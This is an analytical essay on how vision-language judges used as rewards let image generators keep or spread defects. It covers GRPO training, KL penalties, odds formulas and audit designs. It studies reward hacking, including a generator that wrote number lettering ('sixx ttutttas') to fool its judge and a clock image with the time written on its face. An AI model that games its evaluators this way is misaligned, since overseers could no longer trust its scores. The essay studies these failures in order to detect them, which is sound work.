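# Defects that survive or multiply when image generators are trained on vision-language judges

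## How a vision-language judge trains an image generator

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written prompt. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, from which it learns roughly what tends to go with which words. Many developers then add a shorter second stage called reward fine-tuning, in which the generator produces pictures, another model scores them, and training makes the generator more likely to produce pictures that score higher. A scoring model that takes an image together with its prompt and returns a score or a preference is a vision-language judge.

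*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this method. A vision-language model (VLM), LLaVA, described each generated picture, and the reward was the similarity between that description and the original prompt. This avoided the cost of human labels, but the paper notes that details of the prompt earn reward only so far as they are "legible to the VLM". If a sixth finger doesn't change LLaVA's output, drawing it doesn't lower the reward. The method has since spread quickly. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 in a single family of such techniques.

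### The training loop

That family is named after group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers first used on language models. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to flow-matching models, the type behind many current image generators. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same basic structure in the methods that followed.

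In each round, the training program takes a prompt, such as "a baker waving under a shop sign that reads BAKERY", and the generator draws several pictures for it, each from different random noise. The judge scores every finished picture. The program compares each score with the group's average, then adjusts the generator's weights to make pictures that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely. The updated generator draws the next batch.

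People don't do the scoring because there are too many pictures. *Read It Back* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 32 prompts per training step, with 16 pictures for each, and ran 380 steps. That comes to 512 pictures a step and nearly 195,000 over the run.

A generator of this type turns noise into a picture over a series of small steps. In a flow-matching model, the starting noise determines every step, so there are no alternative steps to make more or less likely. Liu, Liu and colleagues therefore add randomness to each step in a way that leaves the overall distribution of pictures unchanged. Each step then has a probability, which the update raises or lowers to make a picture more or less likely. A clipping rule caps how much a single update can gain from changing any of these probabilities.

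The judge gives the whole picture a single score, and only once it is finished. Liu, He and Li point out that the standard method then gives the same credit to every generation step, from the early ones that set the layout to the late ones that refine detail. The score doesn't show which part of the picture earned it, so a badly drawn hand in an otherwise good picture gets the same credit as the rest.

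### Where the score comes from

The older rewards are preference scorers built on CLIP or BLIP, two compact networks that relate images to text. HPSv2 and PickScore are versions of CLIP tuned on human choices between pictures, and ImageReward adapts BLIP in a similar way. These scorers need little compute, but *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a known weakness of CLIP, which tends to treat a caption as a bag of words. It detects the presence of a baker and a sign more reliably than the relation between them.

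Some methods instead use an object detector, which draws boxes around the objects it recognizes, and a fixed rule that turns the boxes into a reward. For counting prompts, Liu, Liu and colleagues used r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref, where N_ref is the number of objects the prompt asks for and N_gen is the number the detector finds. If the prompt asks for four loaves and the detector finds five, the reward is 0.75. This formula uses only the counts, so a deformed loaf counts in full as long as the detector still boxes it.

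The newest group consists of multimodal language models, which take images as well as text and answer in words. There are several ways to get a reward out of one:

- Ask for a number. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGen-R1*, used the bluntest form, a 0 or 1 from the model Qwen-2.5-VL for whether the picture matches the prompt.
- Show it two pictures and ask which is better. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, compare all the pictures in a group this way, and each picture's share of wins becomes its reward.
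- Ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability of the answer. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts and take p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)). With probabilities of 0.2 for "yes" and 0.6 for "no", the reward is 0.75. For a question about whether the picture matches its prompt, the probability of "yes" does the same job.
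- Skip the question and measure how probable the prompt itself is, word by word, given the picture. This is the method of Huang and colleagues.

With the fourth option, a judge can detect an error and still lower the reward only slightly. In a test by Huang and colleagues, the prompt asked for two cats and the picture showed five. The probability of the word "Two" fell, but the reward is an average over the whole prompt. If one word out of forty loses 2 points of log-probability, the average drops by 0.05, and ordinary differences elsewhere in the picture can outweigh that. Huang and colleagues themselves raise this concern about long prompts.

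By the definition above, the multimodal language models qualify as vision-language judges when they read the prompt along with the picture, and so do the CLIP and BLIP preference scorers. Object detectors do not qualify, because they work from a list of object names and return boxes, and neither does an aesthetic predictor that never receives the prompt. Experiments with these other rewards still matter here because the update uses only the reward's numerical value. If a detector gives the same value to a sound bicycle and a melted one, the effect on training is the same as if a large multimodal model had done so. However, a detector's failures are weak evidence about which defects a multimodal model will miss.

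### The group-relative advantage

The comparison with the group average has a simple formula. If picture i has reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the pictures for that one prompt. The update multiplies each picture's contribution by its advantage. Positive means "more of this", negative means "less".

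Take four invented pictures of the waving baker and a judge that scores from 0 to 10.

| Picture | Score | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct sign, normal hand, warm evening light | 9 | +1.00 |
| Correct sign, normal hand, flat light | 7 | +0.33 |
| Correct sign, hand with six fingers, flat light | 7 | +0.33 |
| No sign at all | 1 | −1.67 |

The mean is 6, and the differences from it are 3, 1, 1 and −5. Their squares average 9, so the standard deviation is 3. Some programs divide the sum of squares by one less than the group size, as *RubricRL* (2025) does, which would shrink all four advantages a little and change nothing else.

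The two middle rows matter most. The formula uses no information about a picture except its score, so the six-fingered and five-fingered pictures, which scored the same, get the same advantage. That advantage is positive because both scored higher than a picture with no sign. The update therefore makes the six-fingered picture more likely, but it does as much for the five-fingered one, so this group alone does not show whether six-fingered hands become more common overall. Determining that requires calculating defect rates over many groups.

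If all four pictures score 7, every difference from the mean is zero, and so is the standard deviation. Programs conventionally set the advantages to zero in this case to avoid dividing zero by zero. *ExTra* (2026), a paper on language models that use the same algorithm, proves that the reward part of the update then has no gradient, so that part doesn't change the weights. This is true even if there are three malformed hands among the four pictures. Zhang and colleagues discard groups in which every picture scored 0 or every picture scored 1.

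Near-tied scores of 7.03, 7.01, 7.01 and 6.95 give exactly the same advantages as the scores in the table, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale. A spread of 0.08 points therefore affects training as much as a spread of 8. Wang, Li and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for runs in which the score kept rising while the pictures drifted into an unnaturally dark style. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite problem reported in *Expand and Prune* (2025), that scores bunched near the mean give too little signal. Bunched scores get advantages near zero when a few other pictures in the group score far from them, but small gaps are inflated when the whole group is bunched.

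Pairwise judging removes some of this sensitivity. But if the judge must pick a winner between the two middle pictures and cannot detect the finger, something else determines its choice. One picture then gets two wins out of three and the other gets one, so their advantages differ. This effect should average out over many groups as long as whatever determines the choice is unrelated to fingers.

### The KL penalty

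Training on a reward alone can move a generator far from its starting distribution. Many programs therefore add a KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), which grows as the generator moves away from that starting point. A change is then favored only if it increases the reward by more than it increases the penalty.

In their Flow-GRPO experiments, Liu, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without this penalty, using a detector-based reward for object counts, colors and positions. The model reached 95% accuracy either way, but its score on DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. When the reward was PickScore, leaving out the penalty did not reduce measured quality, but different random seeds began to produce nearly identical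 pictures. Black and colleagues had cited earlier research suggesting that such a penalty may achieve no more than stopping the training early. The Flow-GRPO results are evidence against this for images, since the runs with the penalty matched the high reward and kept the quality, though they took longer to train. The penalty is still optional, and Zhang and colleagues left it out.

The penalty does little to remove a defect that the starting generator already had, because it measures distance from that generator, flaws included. If the starting generator draws six fingers in one picture out of ten, a trained generator that still does so incurs no penalty for it, and one that has stopped incurs a small penalty for the change.

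### The terms, on one shop sign

Suppose a prompt asks for a shop sign that reads BAKERY, and the generator sometimes paints the word twice, one line above the other.

A *blind spot* is a kind of error that does not reliably lower the judge's score. If signs with the doubled word score about as well as clean ones, doubling is one of this judge's blind spots. An *unpenalized defect* is an error that people recognize but that falls in a blind spot, such as the second BAKERY on one of these signs. The *defect rate* is the share of generated images in which people find the defect. If they find the doubled word on 12 of 100 signs, the rate is 12%. A *human audit* is a check in which people, rather than the judge, label defects in sampled images.

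Under *passive tolerance*, the doubling doesn't affect the judge's score, so training neither removes nor encourages it. Under *active exploitation*, the judge scores the sign higher because of the doubling, perhaps because more of the lettering matches the prompt, and training reinforces it. The two can be told apart by painting out the second word, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged and scoring it again. The score will drop if the judge was rewarding the doubling and stay the same if it was not. The test must be precise because training inflates near-ties. A difference of a few hundredths of a point looks negligible, but it can affect training as much as a larger one when the other scores in the group are close together.

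A *structural artifact* is a distorted, duplicated, fused or impossible object or body part, such as a sixth finger. *Prompt faithfulness* is how well the picture shows what the prompt asked for, regardless of how well it is rendered. A well-painted sign that reads BUTCHER is unfaithful if the prompt asked for a different word, even though it contains no structural artifact.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes blind spots to compression. Any scorer reduces many qualities to one number, so different outputs must share a score. The paper also argues that optimization drives models into these blind spots because high scores are easier to reach there. The first claim is hard to dispute. The second requires more than tied scores, because a tie alone doesn't push the model toward the flawed picture, as the group of four equal scores shows. The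 flawed picture must also be easier to produce than a sound one with the same score, or the judge must give the flawed one a higher score.

### Three claims of different strength

Even if a judge cannot detect doubled words, it doesn't follow that training on that judge makes them more common in generated images. That conclusion depends on at least three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Whether a judge misses a defect depends only on the judge, so researchers can test it without any training by using pairs of flawed and clean pictures, as Hong and colleagues did. Testing whether the defect persists through training requires a human audit of the generator's pictures before and after. A defect the judge misses may still become rarer. For example, doubled words might appear mostly on cluttered signs. If the judge marks those signs down for the clutter, doubled words would become rarer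 even though the judge never detected them.

The strongest of the three claims is that the defect becomes more frequent. To support it, the rate after training has to exceed the rate before by more than chance would produce, and a move from 12 signs in 100 to 15 in 100 is well within chance. Even a solid increase does not show the cause, because the judge may be rewarding either the doubled word itself or large, busy signs, where doubling is common.

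## Why a defect that costs nothing can stay or spread

A judge that cannot detect doubled words can still make them more common if it gives higher scores to busy signs, where they tend to appear. A short formula gives the size of this effect in the idealized case where reward fine-tuning with a KL penalty reaches its optimum.

### The ideal result of training

Take a single prompt. Let p0(x) be the probability that the starting generator draws picture x, p(x) the probability after training, and r(x) the judge's score. Training tries to maximize

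(average of r(x) under p) − β · KL(p ‖ p0),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible p with ordinary calculus. The probabilities have to sum to one, so the derivation adds a constant λ to enforce that, then sets the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero:

r(x) − β [log(p(x)/p0(x)) + 1] + λ = 0.

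Solving for p(x) gives

p*(x) ∝ p0(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

Ideal training multiplies each picture's old probability by a weight, exp(r(x)/β), and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) derives the same formula differently and shows that no other distribution does as well. Halving β, which weakens the penalty, squares every weight and so makes the training stronger.

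To get from pictures to defects, add up the new probabilities of all the flawed pictures, do the same for the clean ones, and divide:

new odds = old odds × E0[exp(r/β) | defect] / E0[exp(r/β) | no defect].

E0 is an average over the starting generator's pictures. The odds are the flawed share divided by the clean share, so a defect rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. If the ratio on the right is 1, the defect rate stays the same. A larger ratio raises it and a smaller one lowers it, though never to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under this kind of penalty, every outcome the starting model could produce keeps some probability.

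The ratio compares average weights, not average scores. Suppose all clean pictures score 0, while half the flawed ones score β and the other half −β. Both groups average 0, but the average weight of a flawed picture is (e + 1/e)/2, or 1.54, which raises a defect rate of 20% to 27.8%. So a judge that scores flawed pictures no higher on average can still spread them if its scores for them are erratic. The scores must vary from picture to picture but be repeatable for each one, because random noise averages out.

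*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a related pattern in a mathematical model of language models trained against an unreliable checker. Without a KL penalty, the share of bad outputs approaches 0 if the checker passes good outputs more often than bad ones, and 1 if it passes them less often. With any KL penalty, the share settles between 0 and 1.

### Simple scenes and busy scenes

Suppose a prompt describes a baker waving outside a shop but doesn't specify the rest of the street. Of 1,000 pictures from the generator before training, half show simple scenes and half show busy ones. People find a defect in 10% of the simple scenes and 30% of the busy ones, so the overall defect rate is 20%.

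The table shows what ideal training does under three different judges. The counts are the original ones multiplied by the weights, before rescaling.

| | Start | Busy scenes weighted 3 to 1, defects ignored | Flawed pictures weighted 2 to 1 | Half the defects detected and weighted by one third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple, clean | 450 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Simple, flawed | 50 | 50 | 100 | 33.3 |
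| Busy, clean | 350 | 1,050 | 350 | 350 |
| Busy, flawed | 150 | 450 | 300 | 100 |
| Defect rate | 20% | 25% | 33.3% | 14.3% |
| Defect rate in simple scenes | 10% | 10% | 18.2% | 6.9% |
| Defect rate in busy scenes | 30% | 30% | 46.2% | 22.2% |
| Share of busy scenes | 50% | 75% | 54.2% | 48.2% |

The judge that favors busy scenes would give a clean busy scene and a flawed one the same score. Yet the defect rate rises to 25%, because three quarters of the pictures now show busy scenes. The odds formula gives the same answer. The average weight is 2.5 for flawed pictures and 1.875 for clean ones, a ratio of 1.33, so the odds of a defect go from 1 to 4 to 1 to 3. A second round of equal strength makes the weighting 9 to 1 and the defect rate 28%. A third makes them 27 to 1 and 29.3%. The rate can't pass 30%, because that is the rate among busy scenes, which hasn't changed.

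So passive tolerance doesn't guarantee a stable defect rate. It does so only if the defect is unrelated to everything the judge favors.

Active exploitation, by contrast, raises the flaw rate within both simple and busy scenes. When the judge weights flawed pictures 2 to 1, there is no ceiling at 30%, and two more rounds take the overall rate to 50% and then 66.7%. The share of busy scenes also grows slightly, from 50% to 54.2%, even though this judge gives no weight to scene type, because the flaw is more common in busy scenes.

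A judge that detects half the defects lowers the defect rate, but the 100 flawed pictures it missed keep their full weight, so the undetected share of the remaining defects rises from 50% to 75%. Undetected defects also become slightly more common, going from 10% to 10.7% of all pictures, because they gain some of the probability that the detected ones lost. Another round lowers the total defect rate to 12.2%, with nine in ten defects undetected, and no amount of further training gets it below 11.1%. The same judge would flag half of the starting generator's defects but only a quarter of those left after the first round, which is one way a fixed judge's agreement with outside scorers can decline during training.

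### Rewards that change the scene

The busy-scene effect occurs only if the reward changes what the pictures show. Group-relative training compares only pictures made for the same prompt, so it can't switch to easier or busier prompts and can change only what each prompt leaves unspecified.

There is good evidence that rewards do shift it. *POET* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to rewrite short prompts for an image generator, without changing the generator's weights. A vision-language judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, provided the reward by comparing pairs of the resulting pictures. One rewriter was rewarded for image quality and for matching the prompt, and another was also rewarded for aesthetics. GPT-4o then compared the pictures with those of DALL·E 3. On the generator FLUX.1-schnell, adding the aesthetics reward raised the win rate for aesthetics from 0.476 to 0.818 but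 cut the win rate for matching the prompt from 0.561 to 0.424, even though matching the prompt was still part of the reward. The aesthetics rewriter often added objects and ornament, which drew attention away from the main subject.

The drop in alignment on FLUX.1-schnell is smaller when measured against the original prompts, which had an alignment win rate of only 0.419. The aesthetics reward mostly cancelled a gain that the other rewriter had made. On two of the other three generators, though, alignment fell below its level with the original prompts (from 0.425 to 0.401 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and from 0.392 to 0.317 on JanusPro).

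The quality win rate was nearly the same with the aesthetics reward (0.495) as without it (0.494), though it should have fallen if busier pictures contain more defects. But quality was also part of the reward in both versions, which may have kept the win rate from falling, and GPT-4o may miss the same defects as the judge used in training. POET therefore supports the first part of the busy-scene explanation, that rewards change scenes, but doesn't settle whether busier scenes contain more defects.

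More worryingly, Chen and colleagues also found that when they removed the quality reward and kept the alignment rewards, the quality win rate fell to 0.364, well below the 0.469 that FLUX.1-schnell achieved with the original prompts. The quality reward covered malformed body parts, implausible geometry and impossible shadows, among other things, so flaws of roughly the relevant kind got worse once nothing penalized them. Because the generator itself never changed, the loss must have come from the content of the rewritten prompts. A win rate doesn't show which flaws increased, so human defect counts would be useful for this comparison.

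In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues changed even less. They kept the prompt and the generator's weights fixed and adjusted only the random noise from which each picture starts, to raise the reward. These prompts did not mention race. With HPS or ImageReward as the reward, more than 80% of the pictures of Black subjects were classified as White after optimization. In sets of images that differed mainly in race or gender, the same two scorers generally ranked images of White subjects highest, which is consistent with the shift during optimization.

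None of this measures defects, but it does show that training on a reward can change parts of a picture that the prompt doesn't mention. Such training also sometimes adds people to pictures, and therefore hands.

### When an omitted quality has to get worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about qualities that a reward leaves out. In its model, people care about L attributes, and an optimizer receives a proxy for their preferences that depends on only some of those attributes. Every attribute uses up some of a limited supply of resources. Increasing any attribute raises people's utility, and also raises the proxy if the proxy covers that attribute.

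The paper's first theorem is that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy covers, and raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

For example, let m be how well a generator matches prompts and h how well it draws hands, with m² + h² at most 100 and neither below 0. People value the sum m + h, but the judge scores only m. The generator starts at m = 6 and h = 8, for a total of 14. As training raises m, the judge's score rises throughout, while the total rises slightly, to 14.14 when both are about 7.07, then falls to 10 when m = 10 and h = 0.

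The second theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility below any given level. Roughly, moving the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. (The exact condition is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set.) At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

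These results may apply only partly to image generators. The assumption that utility rises with each attribute seems fine, since people prefer correct hands, other things equal. The condition that optimization runs to completion is doubtful, because training runs stop after a limited number of steps and many include a KL penalty. The floor is also a problem for the second theorem, because a badly drawn hand can make a picture useless but not infinitely bad.

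The theorem's most important condition is that all attributes compete for the same limited resources, which is false for individual pictures. A picture can have both a correct sign and a correct hand, and the starting generator already draws many such pictures, so ideal training only has to make them more likely. This is why a defect can stay at the same rate indefinitely under the odds formula, while an omitted attribute must fall to its minimum under the theorem. Attributes could still compete inside a network of limited size, if drawing better signs used up capacity needed for drawing hands. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes it and doesn't show it.

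I would therefore use the theorem as a reason to look for competition, not as a prediction that unpenalized defects must increase. It also doesn't cover active exploitation, because its proxy gives omitted attributes no weight and so can't reward a defect.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm disappears if the optimizer holds fixed every attribute that the proxy omits, because any improvement in a suitably chosen proxy then benefits people. A KL penalty does this only crudely, because it doesn't specifically protect hands or lettering. Training on the judge that favored busy scenes raised the defect rate from 20% to 25% even with the penalty.

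### What the ideal formula leaves out

In the formula, training can set the probability of each picture separately, but a real generator uses the same weights to draw hands, lettering and evening light. An update that makes warm light more likely can therefore make the generator worse at drawing fingers, even if fingers have no effect on the judge's score and are unrelated to the light.

Further training provides only a tiny incentive to repair such damage, even though the damage moves the generator away from the ideal result. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that any distribution p falls short of the best possible value of the training objective by exactly β · KL(p ‖ p*). Suppose the ideal defect rate is 25% and side effects have pushed it to 31%, with everything else as it should be. The KL distance is then about 0.01, so the shortfall is about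 0.01β. The difference in score that gave busy scenes a weight of 3 to 1 was 1.1β, more than a hundred times as large. A six-point rise in malformed hands would therefore barely change the training objective, even though it would be obvious to people.

There is little direct evidence of this kind of damage in image generators. Abdel Magid and colleagues mention, citing earlier research, that fine-tuned generators can lose abilities such as counting and spatial reasoning. Image quality also dropped when Flow-GRPO used a detector's reward without a KL penalty, which is consistent with such damage. But the detector may instead have given some degraded pictures higher scores, and the drop in quality alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

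Without the KL penalty (β = 0), the formula no longer has a single solution, because every mixture of top-scoring pictures earns the same average reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward itself pushes a model toward a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes this. Whether a defect the judge tolerates survives then depends partly on luck. If a generator settles on one picture for a prompt, the defect rate for that prompt becomes either 0 or 100%. The average rate over many prompts might hardly change, but for some prompts a user would get the same malformed hand every time.

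Group-relative training also departs from the formula, because dividing scores by their spread within each group makes the effective β different for every prompt.

### Repeated training on selected pictures

Even without reward fine-tuning, a judge can shape the next generator by selecting the pictures it trains on. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, point out that this already happens. The LAION-Aesthetics datasets contain generated images that a reward model selected. Midjourney offers users four pictures per prompt, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the ones they chose to enlarge.

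Ferbach and colleagues model a repeated cycle in which the current generator draws K pictures, a judge or user picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), and the next generator trains on the chosen pictures. They prove that when K is very large, t rounds give the same distribution as ideal reward fine-tuning with β = 1/t. The odds formula therefore applies unchanged, even though the selection uses no KL penalty.

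In the street-scene example, selection by the judge that favors busy scenes therefore gives defect rates of 25%, 28% and 29.3% over successive rounds. The effect is weaker when K, the number of candidates per choice, is smaller. After one round, the rate is 22.5% with two candidates and 23.9% with four.

They also prove that if the new generators train only on selected pictures, the distribution converges to the starting distribution restricted to its highest-scoring pictures. The proof assumes that the starting generator produces such pictures with positive probability and that each new generator can fit its training data perfectly. The final defect rate is therefore the rate among the starting generator's highest-scoring pictures. If 30% of those had a defect, the final rate is 30%, regardless of the rate among the rest.

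This gives a precise meaning to a claim in the survey by Wang and colleagues that optimization pushes models into blind spots because high scores are easier to get there. If that means flawed pictures are more common among the starting generator's highest-scoring pictures than among all its pictures, training raises the defect rate. If they are less common there, the same training lowers the rate, even though the judge can't see the defect.

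Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and frogs. In each round the generator produced 50,000 images, of which 2,500 survived selection. When the reward was a classifier's probability for "airplane", the generator collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In another experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. This reward doesn't favor any class by name, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became steadily more uneven. This is the busy-scene effect in real images, with classes in place of scene types. The experiment supports the mechanism, but nobody counted defects, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for malformed hands.

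Mixing in other data limits the drift. When real images got two thirds of the weight in each round, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose. In the street-scene example, if pictures from the original generator get that two thirds instead and K is large, the defect rate levels off at about 22%. Real photographs should keep the rate lower, since real hands seldom have six fingers, whereas the original generator's pictures only pull it back toward 20%.

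How much real data is enough depends on how samples are selected. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with some of the selections made maliciously, and found that a limited amount of real data did not undo the damage. The theory also assumes fixed preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose tastes shift with what the generator shows them, and finds that their preferences can drift.

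Some artifacts grow in these loops even without a judge. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained a series of face generators, each from scratch on unselected pictures from the previous one. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the first generator's faces became stronger in every generation. Each model learns from a finite sample and fits it imperfectly, and its errors pass to the next model. When the researchers biased the sampling toward typical, high-quality pictures, measured quality held up but diversity fell faster.

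A growing defect in a self-training loop is therefore weak evidence that a judge favors it. Testing whether the judge does requires a second loop that selects images at random but is otherwise identical. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad and colleagues found that a fixed set of real pictures only delayed the decline, while enough fresh real data in every generation prevented it. However, their experiments replaced earlier synthetic data with new synthetic data. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) reviews later research in which keeping all earlier real and synthetic images held the error stable.

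### Separating tolerance from exploitation

Suppose audits show that a generator's defect rate rose from 20% before training to 25% after. The street-scene example suggests two further checks. The first is to sort the pictures by scene type and compare the defect rates before and after training within each type. The second is the painting-out test from the shop-sign example, in which the judge scores pairs of pictures that differ only in the defect.

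| Defect rate within scene types | Judge's scores for matched pairs | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | Equal | The judge tolerates the defect, and training has shifted toward scenes where it is common |
| Higher | Flawed picture scores higher | The judge rewards the defect |
| Higher | Equal | Side effects of shared weights, or a shift that the scene types don't capture |
| Lower | Clean picture scores higher | The judge penalizes the defect, and the shift toward busy scenes outweighs this |

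As the bottom row shows, a defect can become more common even when the judge penalizes it, if the judge rewards busy scenes strongly enough. An audit that reports only the overall defect rate would make that judge look worse at detecting defects than it is.

A change in the mix of scenes doesn't rule out exploitation, since rewarding the defect directly also made busy scenes a little more common. A higher defect rate within scene types doesn't prove exploitation either, because "busy" might cover anything from five people to fifty, and training may have shifted the pictures toward fifty. Finer categories help but leave fewer pictures in each. The matched pairs are the better evidence on exploitation because they don't depend on how the scenes are sorted.

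Averaging the scores can hide an effect, as in the case where flawed pictures scored β above or below the clean ones and the defect still spread. Converting each score to a weight before averaging is safer. Editing also leaves traces, and a smudge where the sixth finger used to be might change the judge's score. Retouching a similar area in clean pictures, without adding or removing a defect, can show whether editing alone changes the scores.

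The pairs should also include flawed pictures from the trained generator. Training may have produced a high-scoring form of the defect that the starting generator hardly ever drew, and pairs made only from that generator's pictures would miss it.

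## Wrong counts and the turtles labelled "sixx"

Wrong object counts are easy to study because the prompt specifies the correct number and anyone can check it by counting. In 2023, Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts of the form "n animals". For a prompt that was evidently "six turtles", it produced a picture of eight turtles beneath the words "sixx ttutttas". The generator and the judge are now several generations old, but the picture is still useful because it contains two different failures, one that the judge rewarded and one that it did not penalize.

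### How the reward handled numbers

The generator was Stable Diffusion v1.4. In the paper's main experiments, LLaVA answered the question "what is happening in this image?" about each picture, and BERTScore recall measured how similar the answer was to the prompt. It matches each word of the prompt with the most similar word in the answer, then averages the similarities.

A wrong count can get past this reward in two places. LLaVA might write "a group of turtles", which gives no number. If it correctly writes "eight turtles", BERTScore then compares "eight" with "six", but language models tend to represent number words similarly, so the score probably drops only a little. Black and colleagues note that small changes in BERTScore can correspond to large differences in relevance.

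Writing the number in the picture gets around both problems. Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack, in which a vision model treats lettering in a picture as a fact about what the picture shows. The attack may have worked without LLaVA making a mistake. Recall doesn't penalize extra words in the description, so an accurate answer such as "turtles with the words six turtles above them" would also match the whole prompt. The paper doesn't give the question that LLaVA answered in the counting run, so it is unclear whether LLaVA miscounted the turtles or just quoted the lettering, but the lettering would raise the reward either way.

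### Two failures in one picture

Writing the number in the picture is active exploitation. The prompt doesn't mention lettering, and training probably wouldn't produce lettering that resembles the requested number unless it earned reward. The direct test would be to paint out the words and score the picture again, but Black and colleagues don't report such a score.

The eight turtles are a different failure, an unpenalized defect. The wrong count didn't lower the judge's score enough to stop training from favoring pictures like this one. There is no sign that the judge scored eight turtles higher than six.

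LLaVA may never have responded to the number of turtles, or it may have responded somewhat until the lettering supplied the answer. The second possibility leads to an odd pattern over training. In an invented example, suppose 20% of the starting generator's pictures for "six turtles" have the right count and 1% have lettering, regardless of count. Each round of ideal training gives a weight of 4 to any picture with lettering, 2 to a picture with the right count and no lettering, and 1 to the rest.

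| Rounds of training | Pictures with the right count | Pictures with lettering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 33% | 3% |
| 3 | 57% | 21% |
| 6 | 38% | 75% |
| 10 | 22% | 98% |

The average score rises in every round, but the share of correct counts nearly triples and then falls almost back to where it started. A trick that the judge rewards can therefore also remove a penalty that used to work. An auditor who compared only the first and last rows would find hardly any change and might conclude that the judge had ignored counts all along. If it had, so that all pictures without lettering got the same weight, the share would have stayed at 20% throughout. Only an audit partway through the run could distinguish the two cases.

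### What the turtles leave open

Black and colleagues present the turtles as an example of overoptimization, in which training keeps raising the reward while the pictures get worse. They don't report how many pictures had lettering or a wrong count before or after training. The example is therefore evidence that the judge missed a wrong count, but not that wrong counts became more common.

Wrong counts were probably common before any reward fine-tuning. GenEval, an automatic benchmark that checks pictures with an object detector, tests counting with only two to four objects. In the results that Liu and colleagues compiled, Stable Diffusion v1.5, a close relative of the generator in the turtle experiment, drew the right number 35% of the time. A generator this unreliable with two to four objects could easily draw eight turtles instead of six.

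Black and colleagues also didn't use a KL penalty. For their sample pictures, they chose by hand the last saved version of each model before it began to deteriorate. In the invented run above, that would be around the third or fourth round. Nobody could have found that point from the judge's score, which was still rising.

A different judge gave more encouraging results on a counting prompt. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on "Four wolves in the park", using ImageReward as the judge and a KL penalty. In the sample pictures, the tuned model adds wolves to match the number. ImageReward therefore seems to give lower scores when there are too few wolves, but the samples don't show whether it would penalize a fifth. A judge that always scored more wolves higher would have produced the same improvement at first. Eight human raters compared the tuned model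 with one trained by a supervised method, not with the untuned generator, and they judged only overall alignment and image quality.

Black and colleagues trained on the same prompt and three others, again with ImageReward but without the KL penalty. Within 25,000 reward queries, the aesthetic score for the wolves had begun to drop, which they took as a sign of overoptimization. They report this only for the wolf prompt, the one prompt of the four that asked for a number, but the aesthetic score doesn't measure how many wolves the images showed.

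### A clock with the time written on it

Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, found a similar trick without training the generator on the judge. The prompt was "An analog clock showing exactly 4:45". The judge was asked "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?", and the reward was the probability of "yes" relative to "no". One high-scoring image had "4:45" written on the clock face and hands showing a different time.

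The method searches for a good picture during generation. It develops many candidates from noise in parallel, using a flow map, a type of generator that can predict the finished picture directly from a half-finished candidate. The judge scores the prediction, and the program adjusts the candidate to raise the score. From time to time it keeps the best candidates and discards the others. The generator's weights never change, so the search doesn't affect pictures made for later users.

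The clock therefore shows what this judge accepts, which is weaker evidence than a picture that emerged from training. The search follows the gradient of the judge's score, which Sabour and colleagues present as a way to reach pictures outside the generator's normal range. Group-relative training can only reinforce pictures that the generator draws by itself. If the generator writes the time on one clock face in a million, a training run of 200,000 pictures would probably never include such a face. The turtles show that training can find this type of trick using scores alone, but they involved a different generator and a different judge.

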